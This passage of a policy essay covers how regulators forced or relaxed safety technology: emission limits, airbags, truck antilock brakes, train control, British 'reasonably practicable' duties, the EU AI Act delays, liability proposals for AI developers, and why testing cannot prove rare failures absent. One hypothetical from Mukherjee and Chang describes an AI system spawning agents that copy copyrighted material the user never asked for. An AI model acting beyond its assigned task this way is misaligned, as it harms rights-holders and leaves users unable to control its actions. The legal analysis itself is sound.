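The limits themselves slipped repeatedly. Congress and the EPA granted further delays in 1974, 1975 and 1977.

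| Pollutant | Original limit, in grams per mile | Limit for 1975 cars | What happened to the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41, from 1975 | 1.5 | Delayed until 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4, from 1975 | 15 | Delayed until 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4, from 1976 | 3.1 | Relaxed to 1.0, from 1981 |

Nitrogen oxides were the hardest to control because efficient, high-temperature combustion produces more of them. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if the engine keeps the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.5 to 1. Volvo managed this with an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. In 1976 California tested four Volvos and recorded 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The cars met all three of the original limits while American carmakers were still calling those limits impossible. They also used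 less fuel than the more polluting version sold in other states. By 1981, 69% of new cars had three-way converters or fuel injection.

The Act therefore missed its own deadlines by about five years, but it got a new device onto most new cars roughly on the original schedule. It probably also affected which devices engineers worked on. Congress had hoped for research into new kinds of engine, but the industry put most of its effort into converters that fitted its existing engines, perhaps because there was no time for anything else. However, Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, points out that nobody in the 1970s foresaw that emission and safety rules would lead to the computer-controlled car.

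### Power stations and crash-test dummies

The same Act required states to meet national health standards for air within three years. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide from three coal-fired power stations around St Louis. Their owner, Union Electric, obtained one-year exemptions from the state. When the EPA warned Union Electric in 1974 that it was breaking the limits, the company asked the courts to overturn the agency's approval of the plan, arguing that compliance had become impossible.

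In *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a power company's challenge to the EPA's approval of Missouri's air pollution plan. Congress had told the EPA to approve any state plan that met eight criteria, and feasibility was not among them. A Senate committee had written that polluters should "meet the standard of the law or be closed down". The company could still ask Missouri for more time, so the ruling mainly settled who could excuse it from complying. Justice Powell agreed with this reading of the Act but called the possible result draconian, and believed Congress would have struck a different balance had it been fully aware of that result.

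Congress revised the law a year later. According to *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, a law journal article, it kept the technology-forcing strategy for factories and power stations but dropped the inflexible deadline and made extensions easier to get. Johnson reports that by around 1980, power companies had commercially viable scrubbers that removed about 90% of the sulphur from their flue gases.

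A legislature can therefore disregard objections that its standard is infeasible, much as California later did with microstamping. An agency has less freedom because it must stay within the powers the legislature gave it. The Sixth Circuit identified one such limit in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered carmakers to protect people in crashes without relying on them to fasten a belt. Only about 20% to 30% of people used lap belts at the time, and 1% to 5% used a shoulder harness as well. From August 1975 every new car was to have complete "passive" protection, which in practice meant airbags. The carmakers argued that the agency could require only devices that were ready to install. The court replied that the agency could then never demand an improvement that manufacturers had not already chosen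 to make. It said NHTSA could not require "the impossible" or put a manufacturer out of business, but could make companies spend more on safety research than they wanted to.

The rule still failed because of its test dummy. Safety standards had to be "stated in objective terms", which the court took to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical instrument readings. The specification allowed the dummy's neck to be stiff, flexible or anything in between. The neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head, so two cars with the same airbag could get different results. NHTSA promised not to penalise a company for a discrepancy caused by the dummies, but the court called this promise illusory because officials would decide whether the dummies were the cause. It invalidated the part of the standard about the dummy and sent the matter back to the agency.

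The court was surely right about this. A company can work towards a target it does not yet know how to meet only if it can tell how close it is. Frontier AI companies face the same difficulty because there are no agreed safety tests.

### Why airbags took longer than converters

Airbags still did not arrive on time after NHTSA wrote a better specification for the dummy. GM ordered parts for 100,000 systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976. Ford preferred a device that stopped the engine from starting until people fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated the device so much that Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it. Successive administrations then postponed, revived, cancelled and restored the passive protection rule. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, about 15 years after NHTSA's first deadline.

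Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, treat converters and airbags as a natural experiment, since the government made similar demands of the same companies in the same years. They discuss an explanation by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave that the EPA was more credible than NHTSA. The EPA could grant only one short delay before the carmakers had to go to Congress, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so the carmakers had more to gain by fighting NHTSA.

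Lee and colleagues think this neglects the technology. Carmakers had introduced some version of both devices by 1975, but an early version can be far from reliable, particularly when carmakers have to develop it with their suppliers. Worries about airbag safety were well founded, and in 1971 one supplier was still working on what an inflating bag would do to a child standing near the dashboard. Airbags later saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, but they also caused nearly 300 deaths there between 1990 and 2008. Many of those killed were children, and most of the deaths were in cars built before manufacturers made the bags less forceful.

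Lee and colleagues counted 2,108 successful patent applications for emission controls and 6,357 for car safety between 1968 and 1998. Both kinds rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when the government added few new requirements, and rose again in the 1990s. They then tested whether companies patented more in the year after compliance costs rose, allowing for the general level of patenting in car technology. Companies did patent more safety devices, but the link held only for airbags and not for seat belts, which were already a mature technology. The link for emission controls was not statistically significant.

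The researchers suspect that the quiet 1980s obscure the effect on emission controls, because patenting was unusually high in the 1970s and 1990s even after their adjustments. In their companion paper on emissions alone, they conclude that the rules prompted innovation. This is plausible, but those decades differed from the 1980s in other ways. The cost of compliance is also a rough measure of strictness, because it depends partly on which devices companies choose.

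The patents do not show which explanation is right, because the analysis did not measure an agency's credibility or a device's complexity. If anything, they slightly favour credibility. Inventors responded to the airbag rule, but installation was long delayed, and that depended more on whether carmakers expected NHTSA to stand by the rule. Buyers also mattered. Airbags competed with the seat belts already in cars, and some researchers think manufacturers brought airbags back in the late 1980s mainly because customers had become willing to pay for them.

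### Vinyl chloride and the cost of compliance

A workplace rule from the same period succeeded much faster. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich disclosed that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. They had been breathing vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The legal limit was then 500 parts per million. That October the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut it to one part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

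Manufacturers said that they could not come close to this level. A study for their trade association predicted that OSHA's original proposal, a ban on detectable exposure, could cost the economy up to $90 billion and more than two million jobs. OSHA's own consultants estimated that compliance would cost around $1 billion. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1975 and said that the companies needed more faith in their own technology.

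The companies came close to full compliance within a couple of years. They sealed leaks, automated the cleaning of their reactors, and recovered leftover gas from the plastic for reuse. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress on science, estimated the actual cost at $228 million to $278 million.

The actual cost of compliance is more fairly compared with the estimate by OSHA's consultants, which was still roughly four times too high, than with $90 billion. The $90 billion comparison is popular but misleading, because that figure assumed that PVC plants would close, along with many of the businesses that used their product. It therefore estimated what would follow if compliance were impossible.

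Under OSHA's rule, if no feasible change to the plant could reach one part per million, employers had to get as close as they could and give workers respirators. An employer whose engineers could not meet the limit could therefore stay open and still protect its staff. Few technology-forcing rules have such a fallback, because often there is no equivalent of a respirator.

### Truck brakes that may have added danger

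NHTSA also wanted trucks to stop in a shorter distance. In 1970 it proposed that a truck travelling at 60 miles per hour should be able to stop on a dry road within 217 feet, without leaving its lane or locking its wheels for more than a moment. Over the next six years the agency increased the permitted distance to 245, 258, 277 and finally 293 feet. It postponed the starting date several times, to March 1975 for trucks.

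To meet the standard, manufacturers put stronger brakes on the front axle and added an antilock device, a small computer that briefly releases the brake when a wheel begins to lock. This worked well unless the computer failed, in which case the stronger brakes could lock the wheels, pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife.

In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit reviewed how antilock devices had performed on the road. A trucking company checked some of its new trailers and found that 65% of the devices were malfunctioning. The company's later survey found 48%, and GM's own check found 59%. Radio interference disabled some devices without warning. Drivers disconnected warning lights that would not stop flashing, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock system on its new vehicles as they arrived.

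These surveys covered few vehicles, and trucking companies that disliked the rule had conducted some of them. But NHTSA had little evidence against them. It had carried out no compliance tests in the first year and relied on manufacturers' assurances, the absence of reported accidents and trials of three vehicles. The court held that an agency must make reasonably sure that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous. It struck down the required stopping distance from 60 miles per hour, so that manufacturers could go back to weaker front brakes without antilock.

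The test method had contributed to the problem. NHTSA measured stopping distances on a surface with a specified level of friction, but the friction of a real test track changes with time and use, and mass-produced brakes vary too. A manufacturer that wanted every truck to pass therefore had to build in a safety margin. NHTSA conceded that this could mean fitting more aggressive brakes than was desirable. The Ninth Circuit considered the test to be objective in the sense that had mattered in *Chrysler*, but not practicable.

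NHTSA first required antilock brakes too soon, though they were a good idea. It required them again in 1995, after observing 200 tractor units with antilock systems in ordinary service, and the new requirement took effect from 1997.

### Train control

In 2008 Congress ordered railways to install positive train control, a system that automatically stops a train if its driver misses a signal or goes too fast. A month earlier, a commuter train had run through a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install the system on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

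The railways did not come close to meeting the deadline. They needed radio frequencies, thousands of new antennas and permission to put them up, and each company's locomotives had to work with the equipment on other companies' lines. In 2015 several railways warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law. Congress gave them three more years, and up to two more after that if they had made enough progress. They finished in December 2020, when the system covered about 57,500 miles of track.

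People died because of the delay. In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, after it entered a curve with a 50-mile-per-hour speed limit at more than 100 miles per hour. Investigators concluded that train control would have prevented the accident.

The five-year delay was no longer than the one to the car emission limits, and the railways did eventually build what Congress had asked for. But carmakers could deliver part of the benefit on time, because a converter makes a car run cleaner regardless of what other cars have. Train control on a locomotive doesn't work unless the line has matching equipment. The railways' threat to stop services was also more believable than Ford's, because no rival railway with a working system could have taken over the same tracks.

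### Technology to stop drunk driving

In November 2021 Congress told NHTSA to require that new cars detect drunk or impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The system must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube. Crashes involving a drunk driver kill about 12,000 people a year on American roads.

NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024, and manufacturers would then have had two to three years to comply. In an advance notice in January 2024, the agency was still asking for evidence about which technologies might work, and the rule remained overdue in 2026. Political opponents say the rule would put a "kill switch" in every car. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cut off funding for the rule.

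False alarms are a serious technical obstacle. If sober people make 500 million car journeys a day and a device wrongly stops one in 10,000, it would strand 50,000 people every day, some of them on the way to hospital. Drivers would presumably look for ways to disable it, as truckers did with their warning lights.

The law is also weaker than it looks, because the 2024 deadline bound only NHTSA. Manufacturers have no duty under it until the agency issues a standard, which must be practicable and objective, the same requirements that caused difficulty for the airbag and truck brake standards. If NHTSA decides that no standard could yet meet those requirements, it may extend its deadline by up to three years. Carmakers therefore face no penalty while the technology remains unready, much as they faced none in Los Angeles in the 1950s.

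### What separates the successes from the failures

Researchers and campaigners choose these cases because they are famous. Johnson describes the 1970 Act as probably the best-known technology-forcing law in American history, and historians are much less likely to study a rule that an agency quietly dropped. The cases can therefore suggest what helps such rules succeed, but they cannot show how often they do, and nobody knows that share. It is also uncertain how much of each success the rule caused, as converters might have spread anyway, though probably later.

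A working prototype seems necessary but is clearly not enough, since engineers had prototypes of airbags and antilock brakes as well as catalytic converters. Converters also had the advantage that some companies stood to profit from them. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, Honda wanted to sell engines and GM wanted a return on its investment, so the companies asking for delay could not make a united case. Evidence from the companies that stood to profit also made the penalty more credible, because the government could bar a carmaker that missed the standard from selling cars if another could supply its customers.

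It also helps if a failed device leaves people no worse off. A car with a broken converter pollutes about as much as an old car, but a truck with strong brakes and a broken antilock computer may be more dangerous than an old truck. Regulators can reduce this risk by starting small, as Ruckelshaus did when he let California go first. NHTSA instead applied its brake standard to new trucks nationwide and learned about the faults from truck owners.

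Deadlines have been much less reliable than the technology. When industry was not ready in time, Congress or the agency nearly always postponed the deadline rather than force a shutdown, so a technology-forcing rule is a poor guarantee of safety by any particular year. The dangerous activity continues in the meantime. That was tolerable for exhaust fumes, because another year of the 1974 limits would have added only a little to the smog. It would be much harder to accept for an activity where a single accident could do enormous and permanent harm, since the accident might happen before the deadline.

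## The view that duties should stop at what is practicable

When industry could not meet the deadlines for clean cars and train control, American legislators postponed them. British workplace law largely avoids this problem because its main duty requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" rather than to meet a fixed target. The standard rises as engineers find better or cheaper precautions, but employers do not have to take precautions that do not exist yet.

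### Weighing risk against cost

*Edwards v National Coal Board*, the 1949 case behind the modern test, began when part of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 imposed an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every underground road, and that a mine owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that doing so had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to prop up every road in every mine, but the court wanted it to weigh cost against risk for each road.

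HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how the weighing can work. In its example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at one in 100,000 per year, or about one in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. HSE multiplies that lifetime chance by the number of people harmed and by a standard value, in 2003 prices, for preventing each harm.

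| Harm | People affected | Value of preventing each case | Expected harm over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| **Total** | | | **£9,283** |

If the company only had to spend as much as the benefit is worth, it could stop at £9,283. But under the gross disproportion test, the Health and Safety Executive thinks the cost could be up to about ten times the benefit in a case this serious, so the company might have to spend around £93,000 to remove the risk.

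Inspectors rarely need to do this calculation. HSE says they mostly compare a firm's precautions with good practice, and a firm cannot use a calculation to justify an intolerable risk. HSE also accepts that an old plant may remain more dangerous than a new one, because adding a safety feature later usually costs more than designing it in.

The courts have not fully settled how large the disproportion must be. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court case about damaged hearing, Lord Mance called a requirement of "substantial disproportion" an unjustified gloss on the statute. The court did not need to decide the point, and HSE still uses the stricter test.

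### The European Commission's challenge

A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and does not add "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to court for keeping those words in its law. The Commission particularly objected to letting employers weigh safety against cost, because the directive's preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations.

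The Commission called the employer's duty absolute, but it accepted that employers did not have to provide a workplace with zero risk and might reasonably take no precautions against a very small risk. It mainly argued that the employer should still be responsible if an accident then happened. The British government replied that employers who broke the duty committed a crime, which it thought deterred them more than having to pay damages they could insure against.

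In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case. It held that the directive did not require countries to make employers liable without fault. It also held that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the general duty contained, apart from liability after an accident and the specific precautions listed elsewhere in the directive, so the Commission could not show that the British wording narrowed that duty.

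The British test survived because the Commission failed to prove its case, so the ruling did not establish that the test was right. The Commission's argument is still useful because it separates what an employer must do from what it must pay for. A legislature could require employers to do only what is practicable without limiting what they must pay for.

### Feasibility and common practice in the United States

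American workplace law has a similar limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires OSHA to set whichever standard for a toxic substance best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that the benefits of its limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease, justified the costs. The Supreme Court disagreed. It took "feasible" to mean capable of being done, and held that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of cost.

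OSHA may therefore require a precaution that a British employer could reject as grossly disproportionate, if the industry can manage it. In a 1980 case about lead, the D.C. Circuit said OSHA had to show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm could develop and install controls to meet the limit in most of its operations. The standard was allowed to put some firms out of business but not to threaten the industry as a whole. This test allows modest technology forcing, as with vinyl chloride.

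Practicable precautions can also go well beyond what an industry usually does. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

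In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that AI companies cannot defend themselves merely by pointing to what their competitors do. They think courts may also treat voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what is reasonable. Both points are plausible, but the tug owner could have bought a radio cheaply, so the case does not help someone harmed by a danger that no available device would have prevented.

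British judges have been somewhat more lenient with employers who follow common industry practice. In a 1984 case about deafness among ship repairers, quoted in *Baker*, Mr Justice Mustill said that an employer must keep up to date, but that a court should be slow to blame it "for not ploughing a lone furrow".

### How China and the EU softened their rules on AI

Legislators writing rules for AI have repeatedly started with a duty of result and then replaced it with a more practicable one. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required the data used to train high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that probably no large dataset meets. The final Act, adopted in 2024, requires this only "to the best extent possible" and ties completeness to the system's intended purpose.

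China made a similar change more quickly. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The draft also required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain, within three months, any model that had produced forbidden content. The final rules, published that July, required effective measures to improve accuracy and dropped the three-month limit. The government was apparently less willing to relax its political requirements. The final rules kept a flat ban on content that incites people to subvert state power, although a company cannot guarantee that a model will never produce it.

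The EU's larger difficulty was that companies did not know how to show that they complied. The AI Act sets broad requirements, for example that high-risk systems be accurate and robust, and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to have met the law. Pouget (2023), in *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, doubted that anyone could write adequate standards for neural networks, the technology behind most recent AI. Researchers did not know how to make these systems reliable and were repeatedly surprised by how they failed, so any set of tests would probably have large gaps.

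Pouget expected the standards to be weak, vague or unfinished unless the EU was willing to keep the most complex systems off the market. The standards were unfinished when companies needed them. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several were expected only by April 2027, and that some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act because companies could not comply without clear benchmarks.

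The Commission proposed that the duties on high-risk systems start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, subject to final deadlines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates. They set those dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026.

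| High-risk systems | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a listed use, such as hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Those in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A company that lawfully sold a type of system in the EU before the relevant date may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. HSE makes a similar allowance for old plants, but their British owners must still do what is reasonably practicable.

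The delay does not show that compliance was impossible. The standards are voluntary, and a company may prove another way that its system meets the Act. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are the missing standards, the late appointment of national authorities and the expected cost. Some companies could presumably have complied at a cost, while others might never have been able to prove that a complex system was robust enough.

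Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem. Pouget had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty, that developers should change a system that cannot meet minimum expectations, perhaps by using a simpler one. If the last standards arrive in April 2027, companies will have about seven months to apply them before the first of the fixed dates. If they do not, the EU will again have to choose between postponing the duties and enforcing them without the standards.

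The 2026 regulation also worded other duties in terms of what is practicable. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. A new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. For systems not intended for this purpose, the regulation's preamble limits the ban to cases where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company can meet that test even if a determined user occasionally produces such an image, but it could hardly have met the test in California's vetoed chatbot bill, which required a chatbot not to be foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour.

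If a duty stops at what is practicable, its strictness depends heavily on who decides what is practicable. The organisations writing the EU's AI standards have close links to industry, and Pouget thought this made weak standards more likely. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make these organisations' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

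### The duty is lightest where least is known

The main objection to duties limited to what is practicable is that they require little of people whose activities nobody understands. For example, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which Lord Mance discusses in *Baker*, a mine roof fell and killed a worker because of a rare fault in the rock that nobody had a way of detecting before a fall. The owner could have propped up every roof, but the House of Lords decided that this was not reasonably practicable, because the danger was rare and the props would have been expensive, given incomplete protection and created a false sense of security.

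The judges' reasoning is sensible for a rare rockfall that kills one or two people, but less reassuring when nobody knows whether the danger is rare. In HSE's example of a chemical plant, £93,000 was the most the company might have to spend if the chance of an explosion was one in 100,000 per year. If the chance was one in 1,000, the figure would be £9.3 million. Engineers who know only that the chance lies between these two can defend almost any budget in that range. HSE accepts that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences. It advises firms to use cautious estimates and to lean further towards safety as the risk grows, but following this advice still requires an estimate of the risk.

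OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, had the same problem with benzene, which causes leukaemia. It cut the workplace limit from ten parts per million to one, although most of its evidence came from people exposed to much more than ten. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the new limit because OSHA had not shown that the old one left a significant risk. OSHA gathered more evidence and set the same limit again in 1987, so workers could lawfully be exposed to the higher level for seven more years.

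A firm may even be better off not investigating. In *Baker*, the court held that ordinary knitting companies did not have to protect workers from noise below 90 decibels before 1990. But it held that two companies that understood the risk better by 1983 should have acted by the start of 1985. One of them belonged to a group that had set up a committee to survey the noise in its factories. Mrs Baker's employer knew less, and she received no compensation for her hearing damage.

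The law can reduce this problem by requiring people to look for risks. Courts already expect employers to keep reasonably up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 goes further and requires those who design or make equipment for use at work to carry out any research needed to discover its risks, and then to remove or reduce those risks so far as is reasonably practicable. A similar duty for AI would at least make ignorance a poor defence for a developer that had never looked for risks, though it would not protect anyone from a danger the developer had looked for and missed.

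### Charging for harm that care cannot prevent

Supporters of practicable duties can also answer the objection by saying that the law could allow the activity but impose strict liability for any harm it causes. Fuller described this kind of liability for blasting as a known charge.

American courts impose strict liability on activities they consider abnormally dangerous. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers and judges, summarises the test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting usually meets this test, but driving does not. Under the first part of the test, a company's usual excuse that it could not have made the activity safe helps to prove that strict liability should apply.

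Suppose a drone firm takes every reasonable precaution and earns £2 million a year, but its drones still do £3 million of damage a year. Under a duty of care, the firm pays nothing for the damage and keeps flying. Under strict liability, it loses £1 million a year, so it has a reason to fly less, move to emptier areas or pay for research, and nobody has to decide in advance which of these is practicable.

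Courts are reluctant to use strict liability where ordinary care would prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway tried to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for the cleanup costs. Judge Richard Posner refused, because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak. An AI developer might make the same argument about a failure that better testing would have caught, though it would then come close to admitting negligence.

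### Defects that nobody could have discovered

European product law has come close to strict liability since 1985. A manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product, whether or not it was careless. However, it has a "development risks" defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Supporters say that without this defence companies would hesitate to sell new medicines and machines. Critics reply that it leaves people uncompensated when they are injured by defects nobody could have discovered.

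Courts have read the defence narrowly. The European Court of Justice held in 1997 that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what is usual in the industry. The English High Court limited it further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case about patients infected with hepatitis C by transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to show which. The court refused to apply the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. The patients therefore won, although the facts were much like those in *Marshall v Gotham*, where the mine owner was excused.

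The product liability directive that the EU adopted in 2024 applies to products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It keeps the development risks defence, but a manufacturer must now show that nobody could have discovered the defect at any time while the manufacturer controlled the product. A company that can update a model after selling it may therefore have to keep looking for defects. National governments may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

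If courts follow the reasoning in the blood case, a developer could not use the defence just because it failed to predict a particular false answer, since language models are known to make mistakes. The defence might succeed if a model behaved dangerously in a way that no researcher had yet imagined. The injured person would also have to show that the product was defective, and a court might decide that people are not entitled to expect a chatbot never to make mistakes.

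### Proposals to make AI developers pay

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and liability capped at €2 million for death or injury from a single operation of the system. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive that still required proof of fault but made fault easier to prove. It abandoned that proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

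Fault can be difficult to prove when an AI system chooses its own methods. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks a system for a report on market trends. The system creates other AI agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, the developer can say that it did not foresee it, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts treat the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it should have done. This might expose a careless developer, but because it still depends on fault, it would not help the victims of a developer that had taken every known precaution.

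In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, since nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Courts could do this without a new statute. They might well hesitate, because AI is now so widely used that a judge could find it to be in common usage, and because most uses of even an advanced model are harmless. Weil's argument is stronger if it covers only failures that come from developers' inability to control their systems, and leaves out, say, bad advice about a recipe.

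### Harms larger than any firm can pay

Strict liability works less well when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth £50 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is £5 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is about £50 million. It would not pay £500 million a year for a precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent ten times that amount in expected harm.

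Weil proposes collecting some of the missing money earlier, by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents. Suppose one kind of AI failure usually does £10 million of damage but has a one in 10,000 chance of doing £1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is £100 million per failure, so a court could add that amount to the damages each time. This works only if smaller, similar accidents happen first and courts can estimate how close each one came to catastrophe. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so courts or legislators would have to change this practice.

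Compulsory insurance is another possibility, but it has limits, as nuclear power shows. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the damage an accident could do. They still suggest that a liability cap could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety standards and have a federal body certify them. Such a cap would be risky unless the certification was demanding, because it also reduces what a developer stands to lose. Nuclear operators need a licence as well as insurance, so the government does not rely on the fear of paying damages to keep reactors safe.

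An insurer could in principle act as a private regulator by charging more for a dangerous model or refusing to cover it. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, so for a catastrophe that has never happened they would have to rely on the developer's own evidence that the model is safe.

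## Whether safety can be shown before an activity begins

To price a new danger, an insurer needs to know roughly how often it will cause harm. A regulator who permits only activities that are already safe needs the same information before they begin. Tests can usually provide it for small, frequent dangers, but engineers showed in the early 1990s that testing alone cannot provide it for rare, severe ones.

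### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a firm flies a parcel drone N times and it never falls. Let p be the true chance of a fall on each flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of N flights without a fall is (1 − p)^N. The firm can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made its clean record less than 5% likely. The largest p it cannot rule out is the solution to this equation:

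(1 − p)^N = 0.05

When no failures occur in a large number of trials, N, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 flights without a fall, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for early medical trials. By that formula, if ten patients have no bad reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

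Drug regulators use this "rule of three" routinely. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require it when a side effect has not appeared in any trial, because the drug may still cause it. If none of 3,000 patients develops liver damage and ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 of them could develop it.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly the burden grows as the acceptable rate falls.

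| What the tests must show | Trials needed, with no failures | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect in fewer than one in 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | One large clinical trial |
| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013 | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour |
| Fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | About 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |

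These figures assume no failures. One failure raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the aircraft would need 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion. The trials must also resemble real use, and the product must stay the same throughout, which is difficult for anything that runs on software.

### Why nobody can test aircraft software enough

The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours makes sense for a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if a critical system just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of even a single such failure in 30 years. An airliner has many critical systems, so the fleet's total risk would be higher. But those aircraft would fly only about 100 million hours in that time. If the system never failed, the rule of three would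 put the upper limit on its failure rate at one in 33 million hours, which is 30 times worse than the target. Even a perfect record over the fleet's whole life would therefore not prove that the system met the target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

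Programmers can try to shorten testing by predicting a program's eventual failure rate from how the rate falls as they fix bugs, but reaching a safe rate may still take too long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes. But each bug is rarer than the one before, so finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

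Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a military-style command and control system. Testing it almost 12 times as long made it less than four times as reliable. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one. Testers can check for this only by running the repaired program for a long time.

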